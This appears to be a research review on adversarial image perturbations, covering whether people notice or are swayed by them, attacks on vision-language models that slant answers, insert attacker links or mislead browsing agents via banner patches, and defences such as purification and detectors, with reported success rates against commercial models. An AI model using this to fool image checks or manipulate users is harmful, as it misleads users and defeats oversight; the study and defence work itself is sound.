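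A checker who finds that nearly every alarm is false has good reason to require even stronger evidence before flagging a picture, and would then miss more of the altered ones. A fair test of screening would therefore use long runs of mostly clean pictures. If 1 picture in 1,000 were altered, a participant would have to look at 25,000 pictures to see 25 altered ones, as many as in Zhao and colleagues' test.

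### Time, screens and training

People in SCOOTER could take as long as they liked. They spent an average of 6.8 seconds on each picture, though some averaged 2 seconds and others 21. Those who worked faster tended to do better, probably because people who easily saw the changes moved on while people who were unsure kept looking. To find out whether extra time helps a given person, researchers would have to set the viewing time themselves. Zhao and colleagues don't report viewing times for either of their studies.

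The screen also affects whether people notice the changes. Fazlija and colleagues allowed only desktop and laptop computers and asked people to turn the brightness up fully, but they couldn't control screen resolution or how far away people sat. A picture at ε = 8 might go unnoticed in a phone's photo feed but look grainy when enlarged on a monitor. Testing the same pictures under both conditions would show how much the results differ.

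The participants' backgrounds also limit the findings. Their median age was 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Results were similar for men and women, and every age group could tell real pictures from altered ones. But SCOOTER recruited from the general public, and people who look closely at pictures for a living, such as photo editors, radiologists and content moderators, might notice unnatural grain sooner. People with poor colour vision, whom SCOOTER excluded, would probably miss more of the recolouring.

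The choice of clean pictures can also affect the result. Zhao and colleagues took the photographs for their attacks from a collection made for a 2017 competition on adversarial images. Fazlija and colleagues had rejected the same collection because some of its supposedly clean pictures have watermarks, colour filters or artificial backgrounds. A person asked to find "modified" pictures would be right to flag those. If the clean pictures in Zhao and colleagues' test also came from that collection, the very low rate of false alarms suggests that people were looking specifically for noise and ignored other signs of editing. They might do worse against an attack that redraws part of the scene without leaving noise.

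## Whether the alterations influence people as well as models

People can notice an alteration and still recognise what the picture shows, but an alteration they don't notice might also influence what they see. For example, a perturbation aimed at "wolf" might make a sheep in a photograph look slightly more wolf-like to them. Detection tests can't reveal this influence because participants judge only whether an image is altered, not what it shows.

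Tests of influence also need a different control, an image with an equally strong change that isn't aimed at the same category. Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so people may make more mistakes with altered images even if the perturbation pushes them in no particular direction. The main experiments of this kind all used perturbations computed on classifiers, not VLMs.

### A glimpse of an altered picture

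Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern that wiped out the afterimage. People then had a little over two seconds to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The short exposure led to mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence from the alterations could change the error rate. With unlimited time, people hardly ever confuse a cat with a dog, so such an influence would not show up in their answers.

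The researchers computed each perturbation on ten classifiers at once. They also imitated the eye by blurring the picture more strongly away from the centre, so that the attack couldn't rely on detail people don't see. They set the perturbation limit at ε = 32, twice the largest value common in attacks on VLMs, to make the changes large enough for people to notice on the screen.

In the most informative trials, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane with a perturbation (ε = 40) aimed at "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". If the perturbation only made the picture worse, they would choose the target category half the time. They chose it significantly more often for all three pairs of categories. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It was statistically significant in quick answers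 but not in slow ones.

In other trials, one of the two answers was correct, and the control was the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps the amount of change but breaks its alignment with the picture. On two classifiers that the attack hadn't used, the upright perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed at most 1.5% of answers. People also made more mistakes with the upright version than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the same data and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

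This control is imperfect because a perturbation that follows the picture may cover details that help people recognize the subject, such as a dog's muzzle, while the flipped one falls on the lawn behind the dog. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 other people and no time limit. The error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the original effect may come from hiding useful detail. The result also qualifies the earlier claim by Elsayed and colleagues that these images don't fool people who have time to look, which was based on their own inspection of the images and an email survey of 13 participants.

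The aeroplane trials don't have this problem, because hiding parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". They are good evidence that a perturbation can make people more likely to choose a particular category. But the changes were visible and people saw the pictures only briefly, so the trials can't show whether a subtle change affects someone who looks properly.

### Two nearly identical pictures and no time limit

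Veerabadran and colleagues then tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 with a different task. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions clearly show the same thing, so people can't choose based on the original content. About 390 people took part online in each of three experiments. Each person made 96 choices, and the researchers used eight extra, easy trials to screen out people who weren't paying attention.

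| The two versions | Question | Choices in the predicted direction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, altered so that classifiers find it more cat-like or less cat-like | Which looks more like a cat? | 53–55% |
| Another subject, altered towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 55–57% |
| Another subject, altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other | Which looks more like a cat? In other blocks: which looks more like a truck? | 55–57% |

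Each row uses cats as an example, but the experiments also covered other categories, including dogs, birds and bottles. People's choices were above chance for all of them.

In the experiment with cat photographs, an attack might make a cat look more or less cat-like just by sharpening or blurring it. Mirroring the perturbation avoids that problem, but people found the unmirrored versions more distorted and might have based their choices on that. A separate check suggested that they didn't.

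The cat-or-truck experiment is the most convincing, because people answered both questions about the same pair. Someone who always picks the cleaner or sharper picture will give the predicted answer to only one of the questions and score 50%. To score higher, people have to pick a different picture when the question changes.

The bias grew with the budget. In the cat-or-truck experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at ε = 2 and about 56% of the time on average across all four budgets. If each budget had equally many trials, the average for ε = 4, 8 and 16 was about 57%. The bias at ε = 2 was also reliably above chance in the other two experiments.

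The 2-point difference is solid evidence about the group but almost no evidence about any one person. Together, the 389 people made about 9,300 choices at ε = 2, so luck would typically move their combined score by only half a point. Each person made only about 24 of those choices, and luck would typically move a score based on so few by 10 points.

Several further checks support the finding that the alterations influence people. The bias was spread over many images, and it wasn't noticeably stronger for images with more visible perturbations, as measured by a version of SSIM. Images that influenced people more also tended to have more effect on a classifier that the attack hadn't used. However, the rank correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments, so a particular image's effect on a classifier is a poor predictor of its effect on people.

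Models responded far more strongly. At ε = 2, a classifier that the attack hadn't used made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. We can put both results on the d′ scale, where d′ now measures how strongly the perturbation separates the two versions for an observer:

d′ = √2 · z(share of predicted choices)

This gives about 1.5 for the classifier and 0.07 for people, so the classifier was roughly 20 times as sensitive.

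### Which networks sway people more

Another experiment compared two versions altered toward the same category, one produced with convolutional networks and the other with self-attention networks. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture. Self-attention networks, which many VLM image encoders use, divide the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. The 396 people tested chose the self-attention version as the better cat, dog, bird or bottle between 60% and 63% of the time at ε = 16. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the version with more edges.

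It isn't clear that self-attention networks pull people towards a category much more strongly than convolutional ones. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat-or-truck test separately for each kind of network, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with convolutional networks and 52.5% with self-attention ones, and the difference wasn't reliable. The direct comparison didn't include a second question to check for a general preference, so people may have chosen pictures with stronger edges because they looked more like an object of any kind. They might have chosen the same pictures if asked which looked more like a truck.

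### The dispute over nonsense images

A "fooling image" is a pattern of stripes and blobs, or something like television static, that people can't recognise but a classifier confidently labels as a familiar object. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked people to guess what label a machine had given to such images and to some altered digits, photographs and objects. Across eight experiments with 1,800 people, most guessed correctly more often than chance. When people chose among 48 labels, 88% beat chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

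Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. Guessing among 48 labels gives one match in 48 images on average, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had one. By this rule, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with it. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often people chose the machine's label on average:

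| Images | What people chose between | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
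| Altered digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small visible patch | Machine's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | Machine's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

People's agreement with the machine was always above chance but mostly modest. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with it on even half of the images. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, including one that looked like a chain-link fence.

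Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out what the agreement depended on. In one, people saw ten of the original patterns with four labels each. They chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when those labels shared some obvious feature with the picture. Guessing would give 25%. A glowing orange curve, for instance, might suggest a volcano when the other labels are unrelated, but it looks just as much like a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

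In other experiments, people's agreement with the networks fell below chance when the researchers used the least convincing pattern available for each label, and to chance when they made new static images with a standard method. They also chose patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on these more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were tempting.

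The two sets of findings are compatible. People can see some resemblance between a pattern and its label, but the resemblance is often too vague to identify one object. Zhou and Firestone similarly note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. Dujmović and colleagues deliberately chose difficult alternatives and unconvincing pictures, so their results show that agreement between people and networks is easily lost, not that people never see what a network responds to.

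Neither side's results settle whether subtle changes to photographs influence people. A fooling image has no other subject, so even a faint resemblance to a bagel is the best clue available, whereas a perturbed photograph of a dog still plainly shows a dog. People can also see the marks in fooling images and reason about them, but a perturbation at ε = 2 gives them almost nothing to reason about. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the field's best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after very slight changes. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the brief-glimpse experiment had found a small but real effect. A reader can therefore regard the agreement on nonsense images as educated guessing and still accept the results from altered photographs.

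The dispute is still a reason for caution about the experiments with pairs, because how much agreement researchers find depends on the answers they allow. People who must say which of two pictures is more cat-like will choose one, even if the word "cat" would never have occurred to them.

### Changes that make people see something else

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a far larger effect by computing the perturbations on adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on attacked images. They recruited 119 people online, showed them one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine kinds of animal it showed. The largest ℓ2 norm they allowed for a perturbation, a measure of the overall amount of change, was 30 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

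Perturbations from an ordinary classifier hardly affected people's answers. With the same limit of 30, those from an adversarially trained classifier stopped people from choosing the original animal about 90% of the time. Some of these pictures may have become unrecognisable, since people had to pick one of nine animals even if they didn't know. But when the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing, so unrecognisable pictures can't be the whole explanation. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal with the same limit had no such effect.

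People named the target 55% of the time even when the original pictures were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, rather than from the collection used to train the classifier. The loss of the original category was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it didn't depend on an extremely short glimpse.

Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because random noise with the same ℓ2 norm doesn't stop people from recognising a picture, and because two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. But the changes are large by the standards of attacks on VLMs. An ℓ2 norm of 30 means a typical change of about 20 steps per value and a PSNR of 22 dB, whereas a budget of ε = 16 limits the norm to about 24. The study doesn't show how natural the pictures looked, because participants only named animals. However, in the viewing tests described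 earlier, people detected many images with smaller changes.

These pictures show how efficiently someone can change the content of an image. They would be useless to an attacker who wants people and the model to see different things, because most people also see the target animal.

### Why changes aimed at hardened networks look meaningful

Perturbations made to fool ordinary classifiers usually look like noise, even when amplified, while those made to fool adversarially trained classifiers may look like fur, ears or a beak. This is because the two kinds of training encourage networks to use different features of an image.

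Suppose dogs and cats differ in two ways in a collection of photographs. At thousands of scattered pixels, dogs are on average 1 step brighter than the midpoint between the two animals, and cats are 1 step darker. Dogs also have a large nose that is 60 steps darker than the fur around it. A model trained in the ordinary way uses both differences, because averaging over thousands of pixels makes even the faint pattern reliable. An attacker with a budget of ε = 8 can easily reverse that pattern by moving the dog's pixels from 1 step above the midpoint to 7 steps below it, and people will see at most some grain.

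Adversarial training applies such attacks to every training picture. The scattered pattern then indicates the wrong animal most of the time, so the network learns to ignore it. The nose remains a useful cue because the same attack can only reduce its contrast from 60 steps to 44. To make this network label the picture a cat, an attacker has to remove the nose or draw something cat-like, and people use those features too.

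Researchers call the scattered pattern a non-robust feature because it helps to predict the category but a small perturbation can reverse it. Real networks don't divide their features so neatly, but the results of Gaziv and colleagues fit this account. The classifier whose perturbations influenced people most had been trained against changes with an ℓ2 norm of 3, or about 2 steps per value. Perturbations from a classifier trained against weaker attacks, with a norm of 1, influenced people less. The perturbations shown to people were up to ten times as strong as those used in training, but strength alone can't explain the effect, because equally strong perturbations from an ordinary classifier had almost no influence.

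Training against stronger attacks, with a norm of 10, didn't help further and made the perturbations somewhat less effective for their size. People also needed about twice as much change as a second network trained the same way. Adversarial training therefore brings a network's features closer to those people use, but the two still differ.

Something similar seems to happen with the image encoders used in VLMs. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares how well ordinary and adversarially trained CLIP encoders measure how similar two images look. With the same network design, adversarial training raised the average score from 68.2 to 74.0. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison didn't show people images altered to influence them. But if the account above also holds for VLMs, hardening an encoder would lower attackers' success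 rate and also force them to make changes that carry meaning for people, which should be harder to hide.

The same technique can also help people. *L-WISE* (2024) uses it to strengthen the true category of a picture, which gives clearer examples to people learning to tell difficult categories apart. It also raises the question of whether such a change brings out existing features or invents new ones. An invented feature could teach learners to look for something that real examples don't have.

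### What might carry over to attacks on VLMs

Elsayed and colleagues noticed that perturbations tend to look more like their target when they have to fool many classifiers at once or keep working as the viewpoint changes. In one example, a perturbed cat looked less like a dog as they reduced the number of classifiers from ten to one. They judged this by looking at the images and didn't test it with participants.

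Recent transfer attacks on VLMs have similar requirements. M-Attack-V2 uses several surrogate encoders and many crops of the picture. Yao and colleagues amplified the changes made by its predecessor and saw giraffe-like patterns. Such attacks may therefore influence people more than an attack tailored to a single model, whose perturbation only has to exploit that model's quirks. The cat-or-truck design could test this directly by showing people two versions of a photograph, each aimed at a different target picture, and asking both questions about each pair.

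*Visual Persuasion* (2026) looks for image edits that sway the decisions of VLMs and also tests the images on people. In three experiments, 154 people compared pairs of images; in one, 64 of them each made 30 choices between originals and edited versions. Edits that make an option more appealing may sway people for ordinary reasons, such as better lighting or a tidier background, so agreement between people and models on these images wouldn't show that people respond to the faint signals in a perturbation.

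Other recent work generates ambiguous images from scratch. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) used a diffusion model to draw digits that are hard for a network to classify, such as one between a 3 and a 5, and collected 123,000 judgements from 246 people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) did the same for facial expressions with 66 people. Both start from the idea that people draw the line between categories in different places. If that also applies to altered photographs, an average bias of 2 points could come from a mix of people who are slightly more susceptible and people who aren't affected at all.

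### From a bias to a mistake

An alteration fools someone if that person could give the right answer but gives the attacker's answer instead. People's choices can show a bias above chance without the alteration fooling anyone into thinking the picture shows a cat. At ε = 2, the perturbation might have decided 4% of the choices while people guessed on the other 96%, which gives 4 + 48 = 52% in the predicted direction. It might also have slightly influenced every choice.

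Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked what they were. People made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. In a summary for general readers, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) add that participants typically felt their choices between pairs of images were arbitrary. As with inattentional blindness, that feeling doesn't prove that people saw nothing. Their answers show that they picked up some information from the alterations, but the effect is much weaker than in a classifier that confidently labels an image a cat.

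A weak influence matters most when people are undecided. If the d′ of 0.07 measured at ε = 2 carried over in full to naming a single picture, someone equally inclined toward two answers would give the attacker's answer about 53% of the time, while someone who is normally right 99% of the time would be right 98.8% of the time. With the d′ of about 0.25 implied by the average at the larger budgets, the figures would be 60% and 98.1%. Most photographs have an obvious subject, so an influence of this size would rarely change what people say they see.

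The brief-glimpse experiment comes closer to fooling people, because they missed the correct answer more often even though it was available. But the experiment used ε = 32 and showed each picture for less than a tenth of a second. Gaziv and colleagues got people to report a different animal most of the time, with changes larger than a budget of ε = 16 allows. The pictures that change people's answers most are therefore poorly suited to an attack that has to stay hidden.

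Veerabadran and colleagues nevertheless warn that a weak effect on each person could add up over a large population. Like Elsayed and colleagues, they mention that someone might alter photographs of politicians to make a candidate seem more or less trustworthy. None of these experiments tested such impressions. The participants judged categories like cats and trucks, and those who saw subtle changes compared two versions side by side and knew from the question what to look for. A voter would normally see one photograph, with no such question, and would already have an opinion of the candidate. To test the concern, researchers would have to show each person one version of a portrait and compare trustworthiness ratings between groups. The control would be an equally strong perturbation aimed at something unrelated to trustworthiness.

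## When stealth matters and what can check images in people's place

Much of the research on small perturbations relies on an argument about security, which papers often leave unstated. It has four steps:

1. If a person notices that someone has altered an image, the attack fails.
2. A person looks at the image before it does any harm.
3. A small perturbation budget keeps that person from noticing.
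4. A model that withstands every change within a small budget is therefore secure.

Gilmer and colleagues found more than fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only by a small amount, as measured by a norm.

As the viewing tests showed, people sometimes notice changes even when ε is small, and a model that withstands small changes can still fail on larger ones that people miss. Where the image goes determines whether a person looks at it in time and whether noticing a change would stop the attack.

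### Who looks at the image

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the situation where someone posts an altered picture online and another person asks their own VLM about it. Stealth has some value here because that person looks at the picture. But they also read the model's answer. If the picture shows a shoe and the model describes a giraffe, they will know that something is wrong, however well the attacker has hidden the perturbation.

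Zhang and colleagues therefore computed perturbations that slant the answer but keep it relevant to the picture. In one example, a user gives LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asks how the fall might affect investors' confidence. LLaVA responds to the clean chart with a warning that confidence may suffer, but the altered chart leads it to present the fall as a chance to buy cheaply.

The researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions for each of 15 pictures, with answers in the desired style. They used 40 to compute the perturbation and the other 60 to test it. With full access to the models and ε = 32, they gave 45% of MiniGPT-4's answers a Republican slant and 38% a Democratic one, compared with none for clean pictures. They also got three open VLMs to include a web address of the attacker's choice 22% to 31% of the time. Some goals were much harder to achieve. For example, LLaVA's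 share of negative answers rose only from 3% to 5%.

A user can't check a slanted answer or a recommended link by looking at the picture, so for these attacks it matters that the picture doesn't arouse suspicion. It doesn't have to look identical to the original, because the user has never seen the original.

An AI agent that browses the web may act on a screenshot before anyone sees the page. NVIDIA points out that an attacker may control only part of that screenshot, such as a banner advertisement. The attacker can put almost any pattern in the banner. A perturbation budget for the whole screenshot describes this situation badly because it rules out bright patterns in the banner and allows faint changes to the rest of the page, which the attacker can't make.

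The patches NVIDIA computed were brittle and, as printed stickers, would have needed almost perfect placement. Attackers can make a patch sturdier by randomly moving, rotating and brightening the picture while computing the patch. With screenshots, they also avoid shadows and camera noise, but not changes in the page layout.

If nobody watches a camera feed, no person can catch an attack as it happens. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system meant to keep a group of people out of a building. If guards watch the entrance, an intruder needs a disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without guards, anything that fools the software will work. The disguise doesn't have to resemble the intruder's own face in either case, because the guards don't know what the banned people look like. A subtle disguise may make the attack easier to deny if someone reviews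 the recording later, but by then the intruder has already been inside.

A moderator with a few seconds per image looks for forbidden content, not for alterations. Someone who posts an intimate picture to harass the person in it has to get it past an automatic filter while keeping that person recognisable. Even a perfectly invisible perturbation won't help if a moderator sees the picture, because the forbidden content is still there. If only the filter checks the picture, a visible line or border would work just as well as an invisible change. Stealth might help only if other users would report a picture for looking tampered with but not for what it shows.

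### Attackers who don't need to hide

The real attacks Gilmer and colleagues describe involve obvious changes. People who illegally stream films or sports crop the video or re-film a television screen to get past copyright filters. Viewers can see the changes but put up with them because they want to watch the film or match. Spammers put advertising text into pictures they make from scratch, so there is no original to resemble.

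In 2018, the researchers looked for a real product or service that someone could plausibly attack only by making a change people couldn't see, and found no compelling example. Stealth often helped by delaying discovery of an attack, but attackers who couldn't achieve it usually had other options.

The situation that Zhang and colleagues studied comes closer to requiring stealth. But the misuse they cite is people using generative AI to rewrite real news stories with a political slant. This shows that some people have a motive for such attacks, but it doesn't show that anyone has used an altered image this way.

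Attackers also consider how much effort an attack takes. Papers often justify their work with the example of a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes no expertise, works in any light and always succeeds. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down.

A model that withstands small perturbations may fail on crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained against changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range. The attack always succeeded when the researchers could change background pixels by any amount, even though they left the digit alone. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well. This attack needed a median of six queries to find a mistake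 and required no knowledge of the model.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer doesn't have to alter an image, and can instead submit ordinary pictures until the model makes a mistake. This takes 100 tries on average if the model's error rate is 1%, and 50 if it is 2%. Defences that make a model less accurate on clean pictures, as most of the hardened encoders described earlier do, therefore make this easier.

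### What tests with small changes still measure

In one section of the paper, co-author Goodfellow takes a different view of such trade-offs. He argues that, for security, the number of pictures a model gets wrong matters less than how easily an attacker can find a mistake, repeat it and use it against other models. Pictures made by the fast gradient sign method are a tiny share of all possible pictures, but an attacker can produce one in a single step.

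Goodfellow recommends weighing accuracy on clean pictures against accuracy under attack according to how often attacks are likely. Suppose a defence loses c points of accuracy on clean pictures and gains g points on attacked ones. If a is the share of pictures that come from attackers, the defence raises overall accuracy when

a > c / (c + g)

In the paper's example, a defended classifier outperforms an undefended one only if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the pictures. We can do the same calculation for LLaVA using Malik and colleagues' results. Under the stronger attack at ε = 8, the FARE encoder gained 14.2 points of answer accuracy but lost 6 on clean pictures, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers supply at least about 30% of the pictures. AdvXLCLIP-L gained 25.9 points and lost 2.6, so its threshold is 9%.

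Both thresholds are far above the share of attacked pictures that most services could expect. But they hold only if all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold for AdvXLCLIP-L falls to 0.1%.

Small changes are also useful for testing models, even when stealth doesn't matter. If a change to a picture of a dog is too small to make it show anything else, "dog" is still the correct label, so researchers can test a model on thousands of altered pictures without having anyone label them. A model that gets them wrong is unreliable, even if no attacker would ever use those pictures.

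Gilmer and colleagues accept this reasoning and suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. They also note that researchers mostly train the best defences directly on the measure they use to test them, and that the gains don't seem to carry over to other kinds of change. A good result at a small ε therefore shows that a model is reliable under one kind of change. To claim that the defence also makes a system secure, researchers would have to show that attackers can't easily use another kind.

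### Models as observers

A second model might check pictures when nobody has time to look at them. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on SCOOTER's 2,966 real photographs and 6,924 images altered by its six main attacks. They adapted the participants' instructions for GPT-4o, showed it one picture at a time, and asked only for a rating on the same scale from −2 to +2.

| Pictures | Average rating from people | Average rating from GPT-4o | Share GPT-4o rated below 0 |
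|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |

GPT-4o recognized most of the pictures from four attacks as modified, but did worse on ACA and failed on AdvPP. On average, people leaned towards calling the AdvPP pictures modified, while GPT-4o leaned towards calling them real. GPT-4o also rated real photographs as more real than people did, with an average rating of 1.81, compared with at most 1.03 from people.

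Fazlija and colleagues consider GPT-4o useful as a rough first check. Rating 2,966 pictures cost about $4.90 at June 2025 prices, a small fraction of what a study with people would cost. Newer models may judge pictures better, but the test was fairly easy in one respect, because the attacks targeted a classifier and not GPT-4o. An attacker who expects a VLM to check the picture can try to fool that model too. Vice and colleagues' frequency attacks already shifted VLMs' ratings of how real a picture looked, though usually only slightly.

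A model can flag something strange in an image and still be fooled. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. In one example, o3 called part of the picture "glitchy". In another, it marked the central area as uncertain and zoomed in, but its final answer was still close to the attacker's target.

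Zhao and colleagues explain that reasoning in text doesn't change the image encoder's output. If the encoder's vectors represent a horse, the language model can mention odd texture but has little evidence of what the picture really shows. Zooming in makes the encoder process a new crop, but M-Attack-V2 is designed to find changes that work across many crops.

The software around the model could still use such remarks. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, about a quarter of the GPT-5 answers that matched M-Attack's target also mentioned something odd, such as an overlay. A program could hold back these answers and ask a person to look at the picture, though it would miss the other three quarters.

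### Cleaning the picture

A system can also process every picture before the model receives it, to try to remove any perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tried two methods on pictures altered by M-Attack-V2 with ε = 16. One was JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting. The other was diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

| Treatment | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
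|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Mild purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression made no clear difference for GPT-4o or Claude 3.7. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of simple wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for fine patterns. With the standard rounding table for brightness at quality 75, the finest pattern disappears from a plain area if it changes pixel values by less than about 6 steps, but some broad patterns survive at 1 step. M-Attack-V2 changes values by about 10 steps on average, and when it succeeds, its perturbations often contain shapes that resemble the target. Much of the perturbation is therefore probably too strong or too broad for JPEG to remove.

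Diffusion purification starts by mixing the picture x with random noise z:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

A stronger setting uses a smaller a, which adds more noise. In this experiment, the mild setting was 25 steps and the strong one 75. With a noise schedule that many diffusion models use, these would add noise with standard deviations of about 12 and 32 on the 0–255 scale, or about one and three times the strength of the perturbation.

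The noise hides faint detail, whether it came from an attacker or the original picture. The diffusion model then fills in detail typical of its training images. This does little harm to a lawn, where the exact blades of grass rarely matter. But purification could turn a blurred number plate into a different, readable one, or remove a small shadow from an X-ray. Zhao and colleagues write that the strong setting comes close to regenerating the image. A system that used that setting on every picture would protect the model partly by giving it a different picture from the one the user supplied.

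The success rates also don't show how often the model answered correctly after cleaning. They count only answers that matched the attacker's target, so a vague or wrong description of the original picture would look like a successful defence. To judge whether the strong setting is worth using, developers would also need to know how many questions about clean pictures the model can still answer, especially about small print and other fine detail.

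All three target models are more than a year old, and the results may not carry over to newer ones. M-Attack-V2 succeeds less often on OpenAI's newer models even without purification, so mild purification might be enough for those models. But better attacks succeed more often after purification. On GPT-4o, the original M-Attack succeeded 43% of the time after mild purification, compared with 72% for M-Attack-V2. Neither attack accounts for purification when computing its changes to the image, and one that did would probably succeed more often.

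### Detectors and rare attacks

A system can use a detector to pick out suspicious pictures instead of cleaning every one. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares a picture with a collection of general text prompts. An attack may make a picture closely match the attacker's description but leave an unusual pattern of matches to other text. The detector measures, among other things, how these matches relate to each other, how far they differ from those for clean pictures, and how much they change when the picture is slightly transformed. A small classifier trained on such measurements then decides whether the picture is adversarial.

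Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the detector works well on attacks it was trained to recognise and keeps much of its performance on others. They also examine attackers who know about the detector, which is an essential test. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because a fixed attack produces pictures with statistical traits a detector can learn. An attacker who moves second can look for a change that fools both the model and the detector. By 2018, other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers had reported.

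When few pictures are altered, a detector has the same problem as the human checkers described earlier: most of its alarms can be false even if it rarely flags a clean picture. If h is its hit rate, f its false-alarm rate and π the share of all pictures that are altered, then

share of alarms that are correct = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

In GPT-4o's results, about 4% of the real photographs didn't get a positive rating. If a service flags every picture without a positive rating and catches 90% of the altered ones, and 1 picture in 1,000 is altered, only about 2% of its alarms will be correct. In a test where half the pictures were altered, about 96% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

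For half of the alarms to be correct, the service would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, nearly fifty times lower. Confirming a rate this low takes a large test. If a detector flags none of n clean pictures, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so the developers would have to test more than 3,300 clean pictures without a single false alarm.

Raising an alarm only when two detectors both flag a picture would help if their errors were independent. If each detector flagged 4% of clean pictures and 90% of altered ones, both would flag the same picture for 0.16% of clean pictures and 81% of altered ones. With one altered picture in every 1,000, about a third of these joint alarms would be correct. In practice, both detectors may wrongly flag the same old, grainy or heavily compressed photographs, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

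False alarms do less harm if the system doesn't block the pictures it flags. *VALD* (2026) describes a defence for VLMs that needs no training and lets most clean pictures through after a check that takes little computation. It transforms each remaining picture in several ways, collects the model's answers and combines them, giving more weight to what the answers have in common. A false alarm therefore mainly adds computing time.

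*VALD* acknowledges two weaknesses. The more images its low-compute check passes as clean, the more likely it is to miss an attacked one. And if the same mistake appears in every transformed version of an image, combining the answers reinforces it. Attacks that use many random crops, such as M-Attack-V2, may be especially likely to cause such shared mistakes.

A system could also apply strong purification only to the pictures that a detector flags, so that most clean pictures keep their detail. If the detector caught 90% of M-Attack-V2's pictures and those it missed were as effective as usual, the attack would still succeed on GPT-4o about 16% of the time, mostly with the missed pictures.
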